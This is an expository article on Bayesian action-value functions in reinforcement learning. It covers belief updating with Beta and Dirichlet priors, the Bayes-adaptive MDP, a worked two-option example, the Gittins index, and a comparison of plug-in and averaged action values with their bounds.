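# Bayesian action-value functions for sequential decisions under uncertainty about model parameters

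## Markov decision processes and beliefs about unknown parameters

An action value is the reward a decision maker can expect from taking a given action now and acting well afterwards. Action values are central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act on the basis of experience, and closely related quantities appear in operations research and clinical trial design. A decision maker who knows how likely each action is to lead to each outcome can calculate action values, though this sometimes takes a lot of arithmetic. Often these probabilities are unknown. For example, a doctor trying a new drug does not know its success rate, and a shop does not know how its customers will respond to an advertisement. To calculate a Bayesian action value, the decision maker uses a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown probabilities and revises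 it as results come in. In its full form, the action value also includes the benefit of learning from an action's result, which can improve later choices.

### Action values for known parameters

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability P(s′ | s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, an expected reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of an online shop. The state describes the customer, including the contents of their basket and their willingness to keep shopping. The action is the next product to advertise, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

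A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step from now and 0.81 if two. If a reward of 1 arrives at every step forever, starting now, the discounted rewards add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Write θ for the parameters that fix the transition probabilities, the rewards, or both. For a given θ, the optimal action value Q*_θ(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which takes its name from Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s:

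Q*_θ(s,a) = r_θ(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P_θ(s′ | s,a) max_a′ Q*_θ(s′,a′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The unknown values appear on both sides of this equation, but discounting makes it solvable by value iteration. This method starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q*_θ in each state.

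A small example illustrates the equation. There is one state, and every step offers the same two options. The sure option gives a reward of 0.6. The unknown option gives the same reward θ every time, which is either 1 or 0 with probability one half each. Let γ be 0.9. If the decision maker knows that θ = 1, the best choice is to take the unknown option forever, which is worth 10. Taking the sure option once before switching is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. If the decision maker knows that θ = 0, the best choice is to take the sure option forever, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Trying the unknown option once first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The equation gives a separate pair of values for each θ, and a decision maker who does not know θ cannot tell which pair applies.

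### From observations to a belief

The Bayesian approach treats θ as a random quantity. A prior distribution records how plausible each value of θ is before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability, under each θ, of the observations that followed. Multiplying the two and rescaling the result so that it sums to 1 gives the posterior distribution, and the posterior given everything observed so far is the belief b. When action a in state s leads to reward r and state s′, the new belief is

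b′(θ) ∝ P_θ(s′,r | s,a) b(θ)

where the sign ∝ stands for "proportional to". With the two options above, the update is abrupt. A first payment of 1 from the unknown option has probability 1 if θ = 1 and probability 0 if θ = 0, so the belief moves from one half to certainty that θ = 1. A payment of 0 does the reverse. Taking the sure option leaves the belief at one half, because its payment is the same whatever θ is.

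Most unknown parameters take longer to learn. Suppose an option succeeds with an unknown probability p. The usual prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(α,β), whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1). The likelihood of m successes and n failures is p^m (1−p)^n. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(α+m, β+n). Statisticians call this prior conjugate because the posterior stays in the same family, and updating it only requires counting successes and failures. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, interprets α and β as pseudo-observations, the successes and failures credited to the option before the trial begins, and gives Beta(1,1), the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, as the conventional starting point.

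Starting from Beta(1,1), three successes and one failure give Beta(4,2). The mean of a Beta distribution is α/(α+β), here 4/6 or 2/3, whereas the observed frequency is 3/4. The estimate is closer to one half because the prior acts like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate. After 300 successes and 100 failures, the posterior mean is 301/402, about 0.749. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues consider the prior's moderating effect one advantage of the Bayesian approach, since it keeps a few results from moving the estimate far from the truth. A badly chosen prior can also move the estimate away from the truth. The posterior mean is also the probability that the decision maker should assign to success on the next trial.

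Transitions in an MDP usually have more than two possible outcomes, so the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It has one count for each possible next state, and each observed transition adds 1 to the matching count. *Model-Based Methods*, a 2022 textbook chapter from MIT, works through an example with three states. An agent takes the same action five times in the first state, staying there once and moving to the third state four times, so the observed counts are 1, 0 and 4. A uniform prior adds 1 to each count, which gives a Dirichlet(2,1,5) posterior with mean transition probabilities of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625. The raw frequencies are 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The zero is a problem because a planner that uses it treats the second state as unreachable by that action after only five tries.

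In the chapter, the full belief about an MDP's transition probabilities is a product of such distributions, one for each state-action pair. This makes the belief simple to keep track of, but it assumes that experience with one pair carries no information about any other. For the online shop, that assumption would waste data, since similar customers probably respond to advertisements in similar ways.

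### Randomness, ignorance and point estimates

A probability of 2/3 for the next success combines aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains when θ is known, with epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about θ itself, which data can remove. The distinction is older than these terms in this field. Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, distinguished "first-level" processes, in which outcomes are random but follow known distributions, from "second-level" processes, in which the distributions are fixed but unknown. Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, likewise distinguish the randomness in a process's path from "subjective Bayesian uncertainty" about the process that generates the rewards.

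Both parts can be calculated exactly for the Beta distribution. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the next outcome is the average of p(1−p) over the belief, which is the aleatoric part, plus the variance of p, which is the epistemic part. Under Beta(4,2) these are 4/21 and 2/63, or about 0.190 and 0.032, so most of the uncertainty about a single trial is aleatoric. Over many trials the epistemic part grows faster, because chance variation partly cancels out while an error about p affects every trial in the same way. The variance of the total number of successes in n trials is n × 4/21 + n² × 2/63. For a hundred trials the aleatoric part is about 19 and the epistemic part about 317, so even a modest epistemic uncertainty can dominate in long sequences of decisions.

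The unknown option in the two-option problem is an extreme case, because the variance of its next payment, 1/4, is entirely epistemic and a single try removes it. An option that tosses a fair coin at every step and pays 1 for heads has the same distribution for its next payment, but even a thousand tosses would not help predict the next one. It is never worth giving up a sure 0.6 for the coin. It is harder to tell whether the unknown option is worth giving up the sure payment, since one try might reveal a payment of 1 at every later step.

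Replacing the belief about θ with a point estimate, its mean of 0.5, removes the difference between the unknown option and the coin, since both have the same expected reward. The belief also rules out that estimate, since θ is either 0 or 1. Information is lost in less extreme cases too. Beta(4,2) and Beta(40,20) have the same mean, 2/3, but their standard deviations are about 0.18 and 0.06. One more success would raise the first mean to 0.71 and the second only to 0.67. A point estimate therefore omits both its likely error and how much the next observation would change it, and a decision maker needs both to weigh the benefit of learning. With plenty of data the loss is small because the belief has narrowed around the estimate.

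### Origins

The two-option problem goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. Jacko relays the mathematician Peter Whittle's recollection that it so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone proposed dropping it over Germany. In 1956 Bellman, writing on the sequential design of experiments, considered one option with a known success probability and one with an unknown success probability, discounted future rewards geometrically, and proposed solving the problem by dynamic programming. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, later extended some of his results to other ways of discounting. The small problem above is a version of Bellman's in which the unknown probability can only be 0 or 1. Bellman and Kalaba then stated the general idea of joining the physical state to an "information pattern", the current distribution over whatever is unknown,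 and planning over the pair. They also noticed that for an unknown success probability the pattern reduces to the original prior and the numbers of successes and failures so far. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, brought the Bayesian treatment to MDPs. Martin (1967) turned an MIT doctoral thesis into a book, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*, which Vlassis and colleagues still recommend as an overview of that era's work. Hardwick and Stout (1998), in *Flexible Algorithms for Creating and Analyzing Adaptive Sampling Procedures*, complained that researchers still typically regarded exact solutions as infeasible, four decades after Bellman had shown how to find them in principle. In *Optimal learning*, a doctoral thesis on Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes, Duff (2002) kept the full Bayesian formulation, in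 which the number of combined states grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and used simulation and function approximation to make it manageable.

### Several quantities under one name

In this literature, "Bayesian Q-function" and similar phrases refer to quite different quantities, partly because methods differ in what they place a distribution over. Vlassis and colleagues describe methods that maintain distributions over the model parameters, the value function, the policy, or the policy's gradient. With a belief about the model, Q*_θ(s,a) is a random quantity whose distribution is determined by that of θ. For the unknown option, it is 10 or 5.4, each with probability one half. Bayesian Q-learning, which Richard Dearden and colleagues introduced in 1998, has no model and no θ. It places a prior directly on the discounted sum of rewards that follows each action and updates that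 prior using observed rewards.

The other source is the order of averaging over θ and planning. Choosing an action requires one value per action, so the decision maker has to average over θ at some point, and the result can depend on when. This is because action values are not in general linear in θ, since the Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions and compounds transition probabilities over many steps. Averaging the parameters first and then planning gives the action value in the mean model, the MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards are the posterior means. Planning separately for every θ and then averaging gives the posterior mean of optimal values, which treats θ as if it became known after the next action. The Bayes-adaptive action value Q*(s,b,a) instead includes the belief b in the state and updates it with every future observation, so each action's value reflects the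 information that action would actually provide.

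## The action value of a state and a belief

The Bayes-adaptive action value Q*(s,b,a) is the optimal action value in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, a larger decision problem whose states are the pairs (s,b). The decision maker is uncertain about θ but can calculate how likely each observation is and how it would change the belief. The larger problem is therefore an ordinary MDP with known probabilities, and it has its own Bellman equation.

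### Building the equation

For a given θ, action a in state s leads to reward r and next state s′ with probability P_θ(s′,r | s,a). Averaging over the belief gives the predictive probability of that outcome:

P_b(s′,r | s,a) = Σ_θ b(θ) P_θ(s′,r | s,a)

An integral replaces the sum if θ is continuous. Once the outcome is in, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′. This step adds no randomness, because the same belief and the same observation always give the same posterior. The decision maker then faces the pair (s′,b′) and takes the best action there. Discounting the value of that action, adding the reward and averaging over the outcomes gives

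Q*(s,b,a) = Σ_s′,r P_b(s′,r | s,a) [ r + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,b′,a′) ]

The b′ inside the maximum is important because it makes the next choice depend on what the present action revealed. Action values that are easier to compute keep the old belief there or assume that the model parameters are known with certainty.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) consider the case where the rewards are known and each state-action pair has a Dirichlet belief over its transitions. They call a state together with a set of counts a hyperstate. With the Dirichlet(2,1,5) belief from the three-state example above, the action leads to the first state with probability 2/8, the second with probability 1/8 and the third with probability 5/8, and the counts become (3,1,5), (2,2,5) or (2,1,6) respectively. The probabilities of the next hyperstate depend only on the current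 one and the action, so the Markov property holds. Ross and colleagues note that much of the standard theory still applies, including the existence of an optimal policy that assigns one action to each hyperstate.

The same equation can use the history h, the full record of states, actions and rewards so far, in place of the belief. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, write it in this form, which in the present notation is

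Q*(h,a) = Σ_s′,r P(s′,r | h,a) [ r + γ max_a′ Q*(h′,a′) ]

Here h′ is h with a, r and s′ appended, and the current state is the last entry of h. The two forms agree because the prior and the history together determine the belief. The history form does not require an explicit posterior, which helps when the posterior has no convenient formula. The belief form is more compact. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, point out that replacing the history with unordered transition counts, as Bellman and Kalaba did for a single success probability, greatly reduces the number of states. For example, two successes and a failure can occur in three orders, all of which lead from Beta(1,1) to Beta(3,2).

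A policy π for the Bayes-adaptive MDP assigns an action to each pair of state and belief. Its own action value replaces the maximum with the action that π takes:

Q^π(s,b,a) = Σ_s′,r P_b(s′,r | s,a) [ r + γ Q^π(s′,b′,π(s′,b′)) ]

Since π depends on everything observed so far, it amounts to a complete learning algorithm. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) use this correspondence in *BAMDP Shaping* to treat reinforcement learning algorithms in general as policies in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. They call an algorithm Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected performance over the prior.

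### The two-option problem solved

In the two-option problem only the belief changes, and starting from one half it can take only three values. Once θ is known, the best available value is 10 or 6, as calculated earlier. At a belief of one half, the value of the unknown option is therefore

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 6) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 7.7

The sure option gives a reward of 0.6 and leaves the belief unchanged, so the agent faces the same choice at the next step. The best action then is to try the unknown option, which has a value of 7.7, so the value of taking the sure option now is 0.6 + 0.9 × 7.7 = 7.53. Taking the sure option forever would yield only 6.

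| Belief that θ = 1 | Value of the unknown option | Value of the sure option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 1/2 | 7.7 | 7.53 |
| 0 | 5.4 | 6 |

The Bayes-optimal policy tries the unknown option once, keeps it if it gives a reward and otherwise takes the sure option forever. Compared with taking the sure option first, trying the unknown option lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5, but raises the discounted value of the next step by 0.27, from 0.9 × 7.7 = 6.93 to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Its action value is therefore higher by 0.27 − 0.1 = 0.17.

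If the sure option pays c per step, trying the unknown option is worth 5 + 4.5c and taking the sure option forever is worth 10c. These are equal at c = 5/5.5, or about 0.909, so the unknown option is the better choice against any sure payment below 0.909, even though its own expected payment is 0.5. For a general discount factor γ, the threshold is 1/(2−γ), which falls to 0.5 as γ approaches 0 and future payments lose their weight. Against a sure payment of 0.6, trying the unknown option is worthwhile only if γ is above one third.

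Information has value only if the later policy uses it, as the equation for a fixed policy shows. Suppose π takes the sure option at every belief, even after the unknown option pays 1. Under this policy, the sure option is worth 6 and trying the unknown option once is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9, so trying it looks worse. If the policy keeps choosing the unknown option after a success, the same try is worth 7.7.

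### Learning from a single noisy result

One try of the unknown option settles everything. Suppose instead that an option succeeds with an unknown probability p, that the belief about p is Beta(1,1), and that the alternative is a sure 0.55. There are two steps and no discounting. On the last step nothing that happens can affect a later choice, so the decision maker simply compares expected payments. A success on the first step would raise the expected payment of the uncertain option from 1/2 to 2/3, which beats 0.55. A failure would lower it to 1/3, and the sure option would then be better. Starting with the uncertain option is therefore worth

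1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

Starting with the sure option is worth 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, since the uncertain option would still have the lower expected payment on the last step. Starting with the uncertain option is worth only 0.008 more, but this reverses the choice that comparing means would give. With one step left, the uncertain option is worth choosing only against a sure payment of up to 0.5. The threshold rises to 5/9, about 0.556, with two steps and 13/22, about 0.591, with three, because there are more steps left on which to benefit from a favourable result.

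### Exploration without a bonus

The Bayes-adaptive action value includes the benefit of learning. Many reinforcement learning algorithms calculate values that leave this benefit out, so they add an artificial reward for trying unfamiliar actions. Adding such a reward to the 7.7 for the unknown option would count the benefit twice, because the 7.7 already includes it, in the same units as any other reward.

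The Bayes-adaptive value also leaves out information that cannot improve a decision. Lidayan and colleagues discuss the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that earns a bonus for unpredictable observations gets stuck watching a television that flips channels at random. Watching has no extra Bayes-adaptive value if it would not change any later choice. The fair coin described earlier is a similar case because a toss leaves the belief unchanged.

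Fellows and colleagues conclude from this that Bayesian agents do not face an exploration-exploitation dilemma, and describe the dilemma as a pathology of methods that condition on the unknown true MDP. This is somewhat overstated, because the decision maker in the two-option problem still gives up 0.1 now for an expected 0.27 later, which is a trade-off in the ordinary sense. Given a prior and enough computing power, the Bayesian formulation settles this trade-off with a single calculation. The difficulty is then in choosing the prior and carrying out the calculation.

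### Optimal on average over the prior

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return averaged over the prior. Lidayan and colleagues show that a policy's expected return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP equals its expected return in an MDP drawn from the prior, including the rewards it collects while still learning, so maximising one maximises the other. The resulting policy may not be the best one for the true θ.

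In the two-option problem, the Bayes-optimal policy earns 10 if θ = 1 and 5.4 if θ = 0, for an average of 7.7. Always taking the sure option earns 6 in both cases, so it is the better policy if θ = 0, but no policy that starts without knowing θ averages more than 7.7. Someone who learned θ before the first step would average 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Guez and colleagues state that, in general, the expected performance of the Bayes-optimal policy cannot exceed that of the policy that is optimal for the known model. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 2026, attributes the shortfall to early exploration and gives the example of a racing driver who loses time in the first practice session by braking a few times to find out how slippery the track is.

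A decision maker who follows a Bayes-optimal policy may also never learn the true parameters. If the sure option paid 0.95 instead of 0.6, taking it forever would be worth 9.5 and trying the unknown option 9.275. The decision maker would never try the unknown option, and half the time would miss one that pays 1 at every step. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed and has a 10% chance of finding better food on a neighbouring bush. If it discounts the future heavily enough, the Bayes-optimal choice is to stay and eat. Leaving the truth undiscovered is correct when the expected gain from further learning is smaller than the reward given up to learn, although it can look like a failure if an algorithm is judged by whether it eventually finds the optimal policy.

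### The unknown parameter as a hidden state

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is a problem in which the decision maker cannot see the full state and has to infer it from observations. An MDP with unknown parameters is a special case in which the hidden part of the state is θ, which never changes, and the observations are the rewards and the visible states. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace this view to work on "dual control" in the 1960s, in which a controller's actions both steer a system and reveal how it behaves. Planning over beliefs about the hidden state is a standard step in solving a POMDP, and in this special case it gives the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

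The connection also explains why the optimal value function is convex in the belief. A fixed plan specifies an action after every possible sequence of observations. Its value at a belief is the average of its values under each θ, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions over all plans, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Smallwood and Sondik showed in 1973 that finitely many of these functions are enough when the number of steps is finite and there are finitely many hidden states, actions and observations. Many POMDP algorithms use this result.

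Let q be the probability that θ = 1. In the two-option problem, the optimal value is the larger of two linear functions of q, even with an infinite horizon. Taking the sure option forever is worth 6 for any q. Trying the unknown option once and then doing what is best is worth 10q + 5.4(1−q). The two are equal at q ≈ 0.13, so the decision maker should try the unknown option even if q is only one in seven.

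The physical state may also be hidden. A doctor, for example, sees a patient's symptoms but not the illness, and may be unsure how well each treatment works. Ross and colleagues extend the Bayes-adaptive model to such problems. Updating the belief is then harder, because a decision maker who cannot tell which transition took place does not know which count to increase. The posterior becomes a mixture with a separate set of counts for each possible sequence of hidden states.

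### The Gittins index

In a multi-armed bandit, the decision maker repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, with unknown payments. The decision maker tracks only the belief about each arm, since there is no physical state. Dynamic programming solves the problem in principle, but the joint belief covers every arm and soon becomes too large to handle. John Gittins found a practical solution for rewards discounted over an infinite future. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) summarises the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

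The Gittins index of an arm is defined by considering that arm alone. At every step, the decision maker can either play the arm or stop for a fixed payment, and the index is the payment at which the two choices are equally good. For the unknown option above, a stopping payment of α makes one try worth 5 + 0.45α, which equals α at about 9.09. This lump sum is equivalent to 0.909 per step over an infinite future with γ = 0.9, which is the threshold found earlier. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, give an equivalent definition of the index as the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that any stopping rule can achieve. Stopping after a reward of 0 gives an expected discounted reward of 5 over an expected discounted time of 5.5, so the ratio is again 0.909.

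By the optimality theorem, a policy is optimal if and only if it always plays an arm with the highest index. This breaks the problem into a smaller one for each arm. Ten arms with Beta beliefs have a joint belief of twenty numbers, but each index depends on only two. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) notes that, in practice, a single table of indices serves trials with any number of treatments.

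An example from Scully and Terenin shows how the index differs from looking one step ahead. A decision maker has a prize of 10 and can open one or both of two boxes, paying 1 for each and keeping only the best prize at the end. The first box contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If only one box could be opened, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6 for the second. When both are available, opening the second box first, and the first box only if the second is empty, has an expected value of 11.4, against 11.3 for the reverse order. A calculation that counts only the next piece of information can therefore choose the wrong action. The index is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so opening the box with the higher index first gives the right order.

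An index can be hard to calculate. For an arm with a Beta(1,1) belief and γ = 0.9, playing until the first failure gives an expected discounted reward of about 1.73 over an expected discounted time of about 2.56. The index is therefore at least about 0.68, well above the mean of 0.5. Better rules allow some failures after a run of successes, but finding the best rule involves infinitely many possible counts, so the calculation must stop at some point and approximate the rest. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) shows that the calculation is manageable for common cases such as success-or-failure and normally distributed rewards, despite its reputation for difficulty.

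The theorem requires the arms to be independent, and each arm must stay exactly as it was while the decision maker plays another. In a general MDP, an action also changes the physical state, which affects the value of every other action. The theorem also requires an infinite discounted horizon. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a counterexample with two steps, no discounting and two arms with normally distributed beliefs. The belief about the first arm has mean 0 and variance 1, and the belief about the second has variance 1/2. The second arm has the higher index once its mean exceeds about 0.082, but playing it is Bayes-optimal only above about 0.116. The loss from following the index is usually slight, and in the paper's experiments with two arms and short horizons, the two strategies behaved almost identically.

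### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Outside such special cases, the number of beliefs is the main obstacle. If every state can follow every other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |S|^t reachable hyperstates after t steps, where |S| is the number of physical states, even before allowing for different actions. Bellman called this growth "the problem of the expanding grid".

Dimitrakakis (2018), in *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search*, gives a formula for how many steps ahead a planner must look. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the planner must look 44 steps ahead to guarantee a result within 0.1 of the optimum. If each step offers two actions with two possible outcomes each, there are 4^44 possible futures, or about 3 × 10^26. In a bandit, merging histories with the same counts greatly reduces the number of cases. Two arms with Beta beliefs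 have four counts, and 44 results can be spread over them in only 16,215 ways. An MDP with five states and two actions has fifty transition counts, over which 44 results can be spread in about 7 × 10^26 ways. Not all of these combinations can occur along a single path, but far too many can for a planner to enumerate them.

Fellows and colleagues list two further difficulties that arise before planning begins. Keeping an accurate posterior over the transition probabilities is hard even with few state variables, and averaging over that posterior requires high-dimensional integrals. Both steps are trivial with the Dirichlet beliefs used here, so the figures above understate the difficulty of realistic problems.

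Recent work still takes the Bayes-adaptive value as its target. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), for example, uses it to look for policies that maximize the probability of satisfying a formally specified task in an unknown MDP. But this value can be calculated exactly only for small problems. *EUBRL* (2025) calls full planning over states and beliefs "typically intractable" and uses a simpler method that holds the belief fixed during planning.

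## Plug-in and other averaged action values compared

*EUBRL* holds the belief fixed during planning, which is one of several ways to calculate an action value from a posterior without planning over future beliefs. Given the same belief b, these methods can recommend different actions, depending on whether they average over θ before or after maximising over actions.

### Five values from one belief

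The plug-in action value is Q*_θ(s,a) computed as if a single estimate of θ were true, with no averaging. The estimate is either the value that makes the observed data most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate) or the value with the highest posterior probability. In the two-option problem, θ = 1 and θ = 0 are equally probable, so a tiny shift in the belief can switch the plug-in values from those for one θ to those for the other.

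The mean model averages the parameters before any maximisation. In this model, the unknown option gives a reward of 0.5 per step, so the best plan is to take the sure option forever, which is worth 6. Trying the unknown option first is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9. This calculation uses the same averages at every future step, so it assumes that the belief never changes. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) distinguishes planning with a frozen belief from planning over beliefs, calling them "different decision problems".

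The value of the best fixed policy also leaves out learning, but it averages values instead of parameters. A fixed policy assigns an action to each physical state and never changes in response to what the decision maker observes. Its action value is

max_π Σ_θ b(θ) Q^π_θ(s,a)

where Q^π_θ(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a and then following π when the parameters are θ. There is one maximum, over whole policies, and the average is inside it. In the two-option problem the best fixed policy takes the sure option at every step, which again gives 5.9 and 6.

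The posterior mean of optimal values reverses the order:

Σ_θ b(θ) Q*_θ(s,a)

All the maximisation is now inside the average, so each θ has its own optimal policy from the second step onwards. Only a decision maker who knew θ by then could be sure of following the right one. The unknown option is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 7.7 and the sure option 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.8.

The Bayes-adaptive value alternates between averaging over the next observation and maximising over the next action.

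| Value | Place of the average | Assumption about learning | Unknown option | Sure option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, θ = 1 | None | θ is already known | 10 | 9.6 |
| Plug-in, θ = 0 | None | θ is already known | 5.4 | 6 |
| Mean model | Before every maximum | The belief never changes | 5.9 | 6 |
| Best fixed policy | Inside one maximum over policies | Observations never change the policy | 5.9 | 6 |
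| Posterior mean of optimal values | Outside every maximum | θ becomes known after the next action | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Bayes-adaptive | Between successive maxima | Each observation updates the belief | 7.7 | 7.53 |

Of the methods that use the whole belief, only the Bayes-adaptive calculation recommends trying the unknown option. The plug-in value also recommends it if the estimate is 1, but not because of anything the decision maker would learn. Suppose the sure option paid 0.95 and θ = 1 had probability 0.51. The plug-in values would be 10 for the unknown option and 9.95 for the sure one, so a decision maker using them would choose the unknown option. That would be a mistake, because the Bayes-adaptive values are about 9.29 for the unknown option and 9.5 for the sure one.

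### Why neither average credits information

The mean model and the posterior mean of optimal values rank the two options in the same way, although they make opposite assumptions about learning. In the mean model, the decision maker learns nothing from either option, so the later steps are worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 in both cases. In the posterior mean of optimal values, the decision maker learns θ after either option, so the later steps are worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 in both cases. Both rankings therefore depend only on the immediate rewards, 0.5 and 0.6.

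The same cancellation occurs for any sure payment c up to 1. If c is at least 0.5, the mean-model values are 0.5 + 9c for the unknown option and 10c for the sure one. If c is lower, they are 5 and c + 4.5. The posterior means of the optimal values are 5 + 4.5c for the unknown option and 4.5 + 5.5c for the sure one. The sure option's value minus the unknown option's is always c − 0.5, so both methods switch at c = 0.5. This threshold equals the unknown option's expected payment and is far below the Bayes-adaptive threshold of 0.909.

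The results are similar when the belief varies instead of the payment. Let q be the probability that θ = 1 and keep the sure payment at 0.6. Both averages are higher for the unknown option only when q exceeds 0.6, and a plug-in value based on the most probable θ is higher for it when q exceeds 0.5. The Bayes-optimal policy already tries the unknown option at q = 0.14.

This is a general property of bandits. A bandit has no physical state to change, so the optimal value of arm a under θ is its expected reward plus γ times a continuation that is the same for all arms. Averaging over θ keeps that common term, so acting greedily on the result means playing the arm with the highest posterior mean reward. In an MDP with several physical states, actions lead to different states, so the later terms no longer cancel and the two averages can rank actions differently.

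### Bounds on the Bayes-adaptive value

Although these averages can rank actions wrongly, they limit how large or small the Bayes-adaptive value can be. Write V*_θ(s) for the highest optimal action value in state s when θ is known, and V*(s,b) for the highest Bayes-adaptive action value. Let π̄ be the optimal policy of the mean model and V^π̄_θ(s) its expected return under θ. Dimitrakakis (2018), in *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration*, a corrected version of a 2008 conference paper, proves that

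Σ_θ b(θ) V*_θ(s) ≥ V*(s,b) ≥ Σ_θ b(θ) V^π̄_θ(s)

V*(s,b) is the maximum of Σ_θ b(θ) V^π_θ(s) over all policies π, including those that react to everything observed so far. The mean model's policy is one of these, so its average return is at most V*(s,b), which proves the lower bound. For the upper bound, V^π_θ(s) ≤ V*_θ(s) for every π and θ, because an agent that knows θ can do at least as well as π. Averaging over the belief gives Σ_θ b(θ) V^π_θ(s) ≤ Σ_θ b(θ) V*_θ(s) for every π, so the maximum V*(s,b) satisfies the same bound.

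For the two-option problem the three numbers are 8, 7.7 and 6. *Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) calls the average of the solutions found with full knowledge the "wait-and-see solution", and compares it with the solution that takes the uncertainty into account and with the result of planning for the average scenario. Operations researchers call the difference between the first two values the expected value of perfect information, here 8 − 7.7 = 0.3, and the difference between the last two the value of the stochastic solution, here 7.7 − 6 = 1.7. So most of the possible improvement over the mean model is available without knowing θ in advance.

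The lower bound uses the mean model's policy, evaluated under each θ. That policy's value in the mean model is not a bound. Suppose a route crosses two bridges and exactly one of them is open, with equal probability. In the mean model each bridge is open half the time, independently, so the traveller gets through with probability 1/4. In reality the traveller can never get through, so the mean model's value can exceed even the upper bound.

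These averages usually have no closed form, so Dimitrakakis estimates both by sampling. To estimate the upper bound, a planner draws several values of θ from the belief, solves the MDP for each and averages the optimal values. To estimate the lower bound, it solves the mean model once and evaluates that policy in each sampled MDP. The number of samples needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the likely error of an average of bounded quantities. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, about 185 samples bring the estimated upper bound within 1 of its true value with 95% confidence. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many samples.

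### Where the upper bound is tight

The upper bound also holds for each action separately, since the posterior mean of optimal values is never below the Bayes-adaptive value of the same action. Suppose that action a changes the belief to b′ and the state to s′. The two values count the same immediate reward, so they can differ only in what follows:

Σ_θ b(θ) Q*_θ(s,a) − Q*(s,b,a) = γ E[ Σ_θ b′(θ) V*_θ(s′) − V*(s′,b′) ]

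If the action reveals θ, then b′ is certain and the right-hand side is zero, so both methods give 7.7 for the unknown option. The sure option leaves the belief at one half, where the upper bound exceeds the Bayes-adaptive value by 8 − 7.7 = 0.3. Discounting that by one step gives 0.27, the difference between 7.8 and 7.53. This is the value of learning θ one step from now. The averaged value includes it even though the sure option reveals nothing, and the error is large enough to reverse the ranking of the two options.

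A decision maker who acts greedily on the averaged value therefore takes the sure option, expecting to know θ at the next step. But the belief is still unchanged then, so the same calculation selects the sure option again. The decision maker repeats this choice forever and earns 6, although the averaged value was 7.8 throughout.

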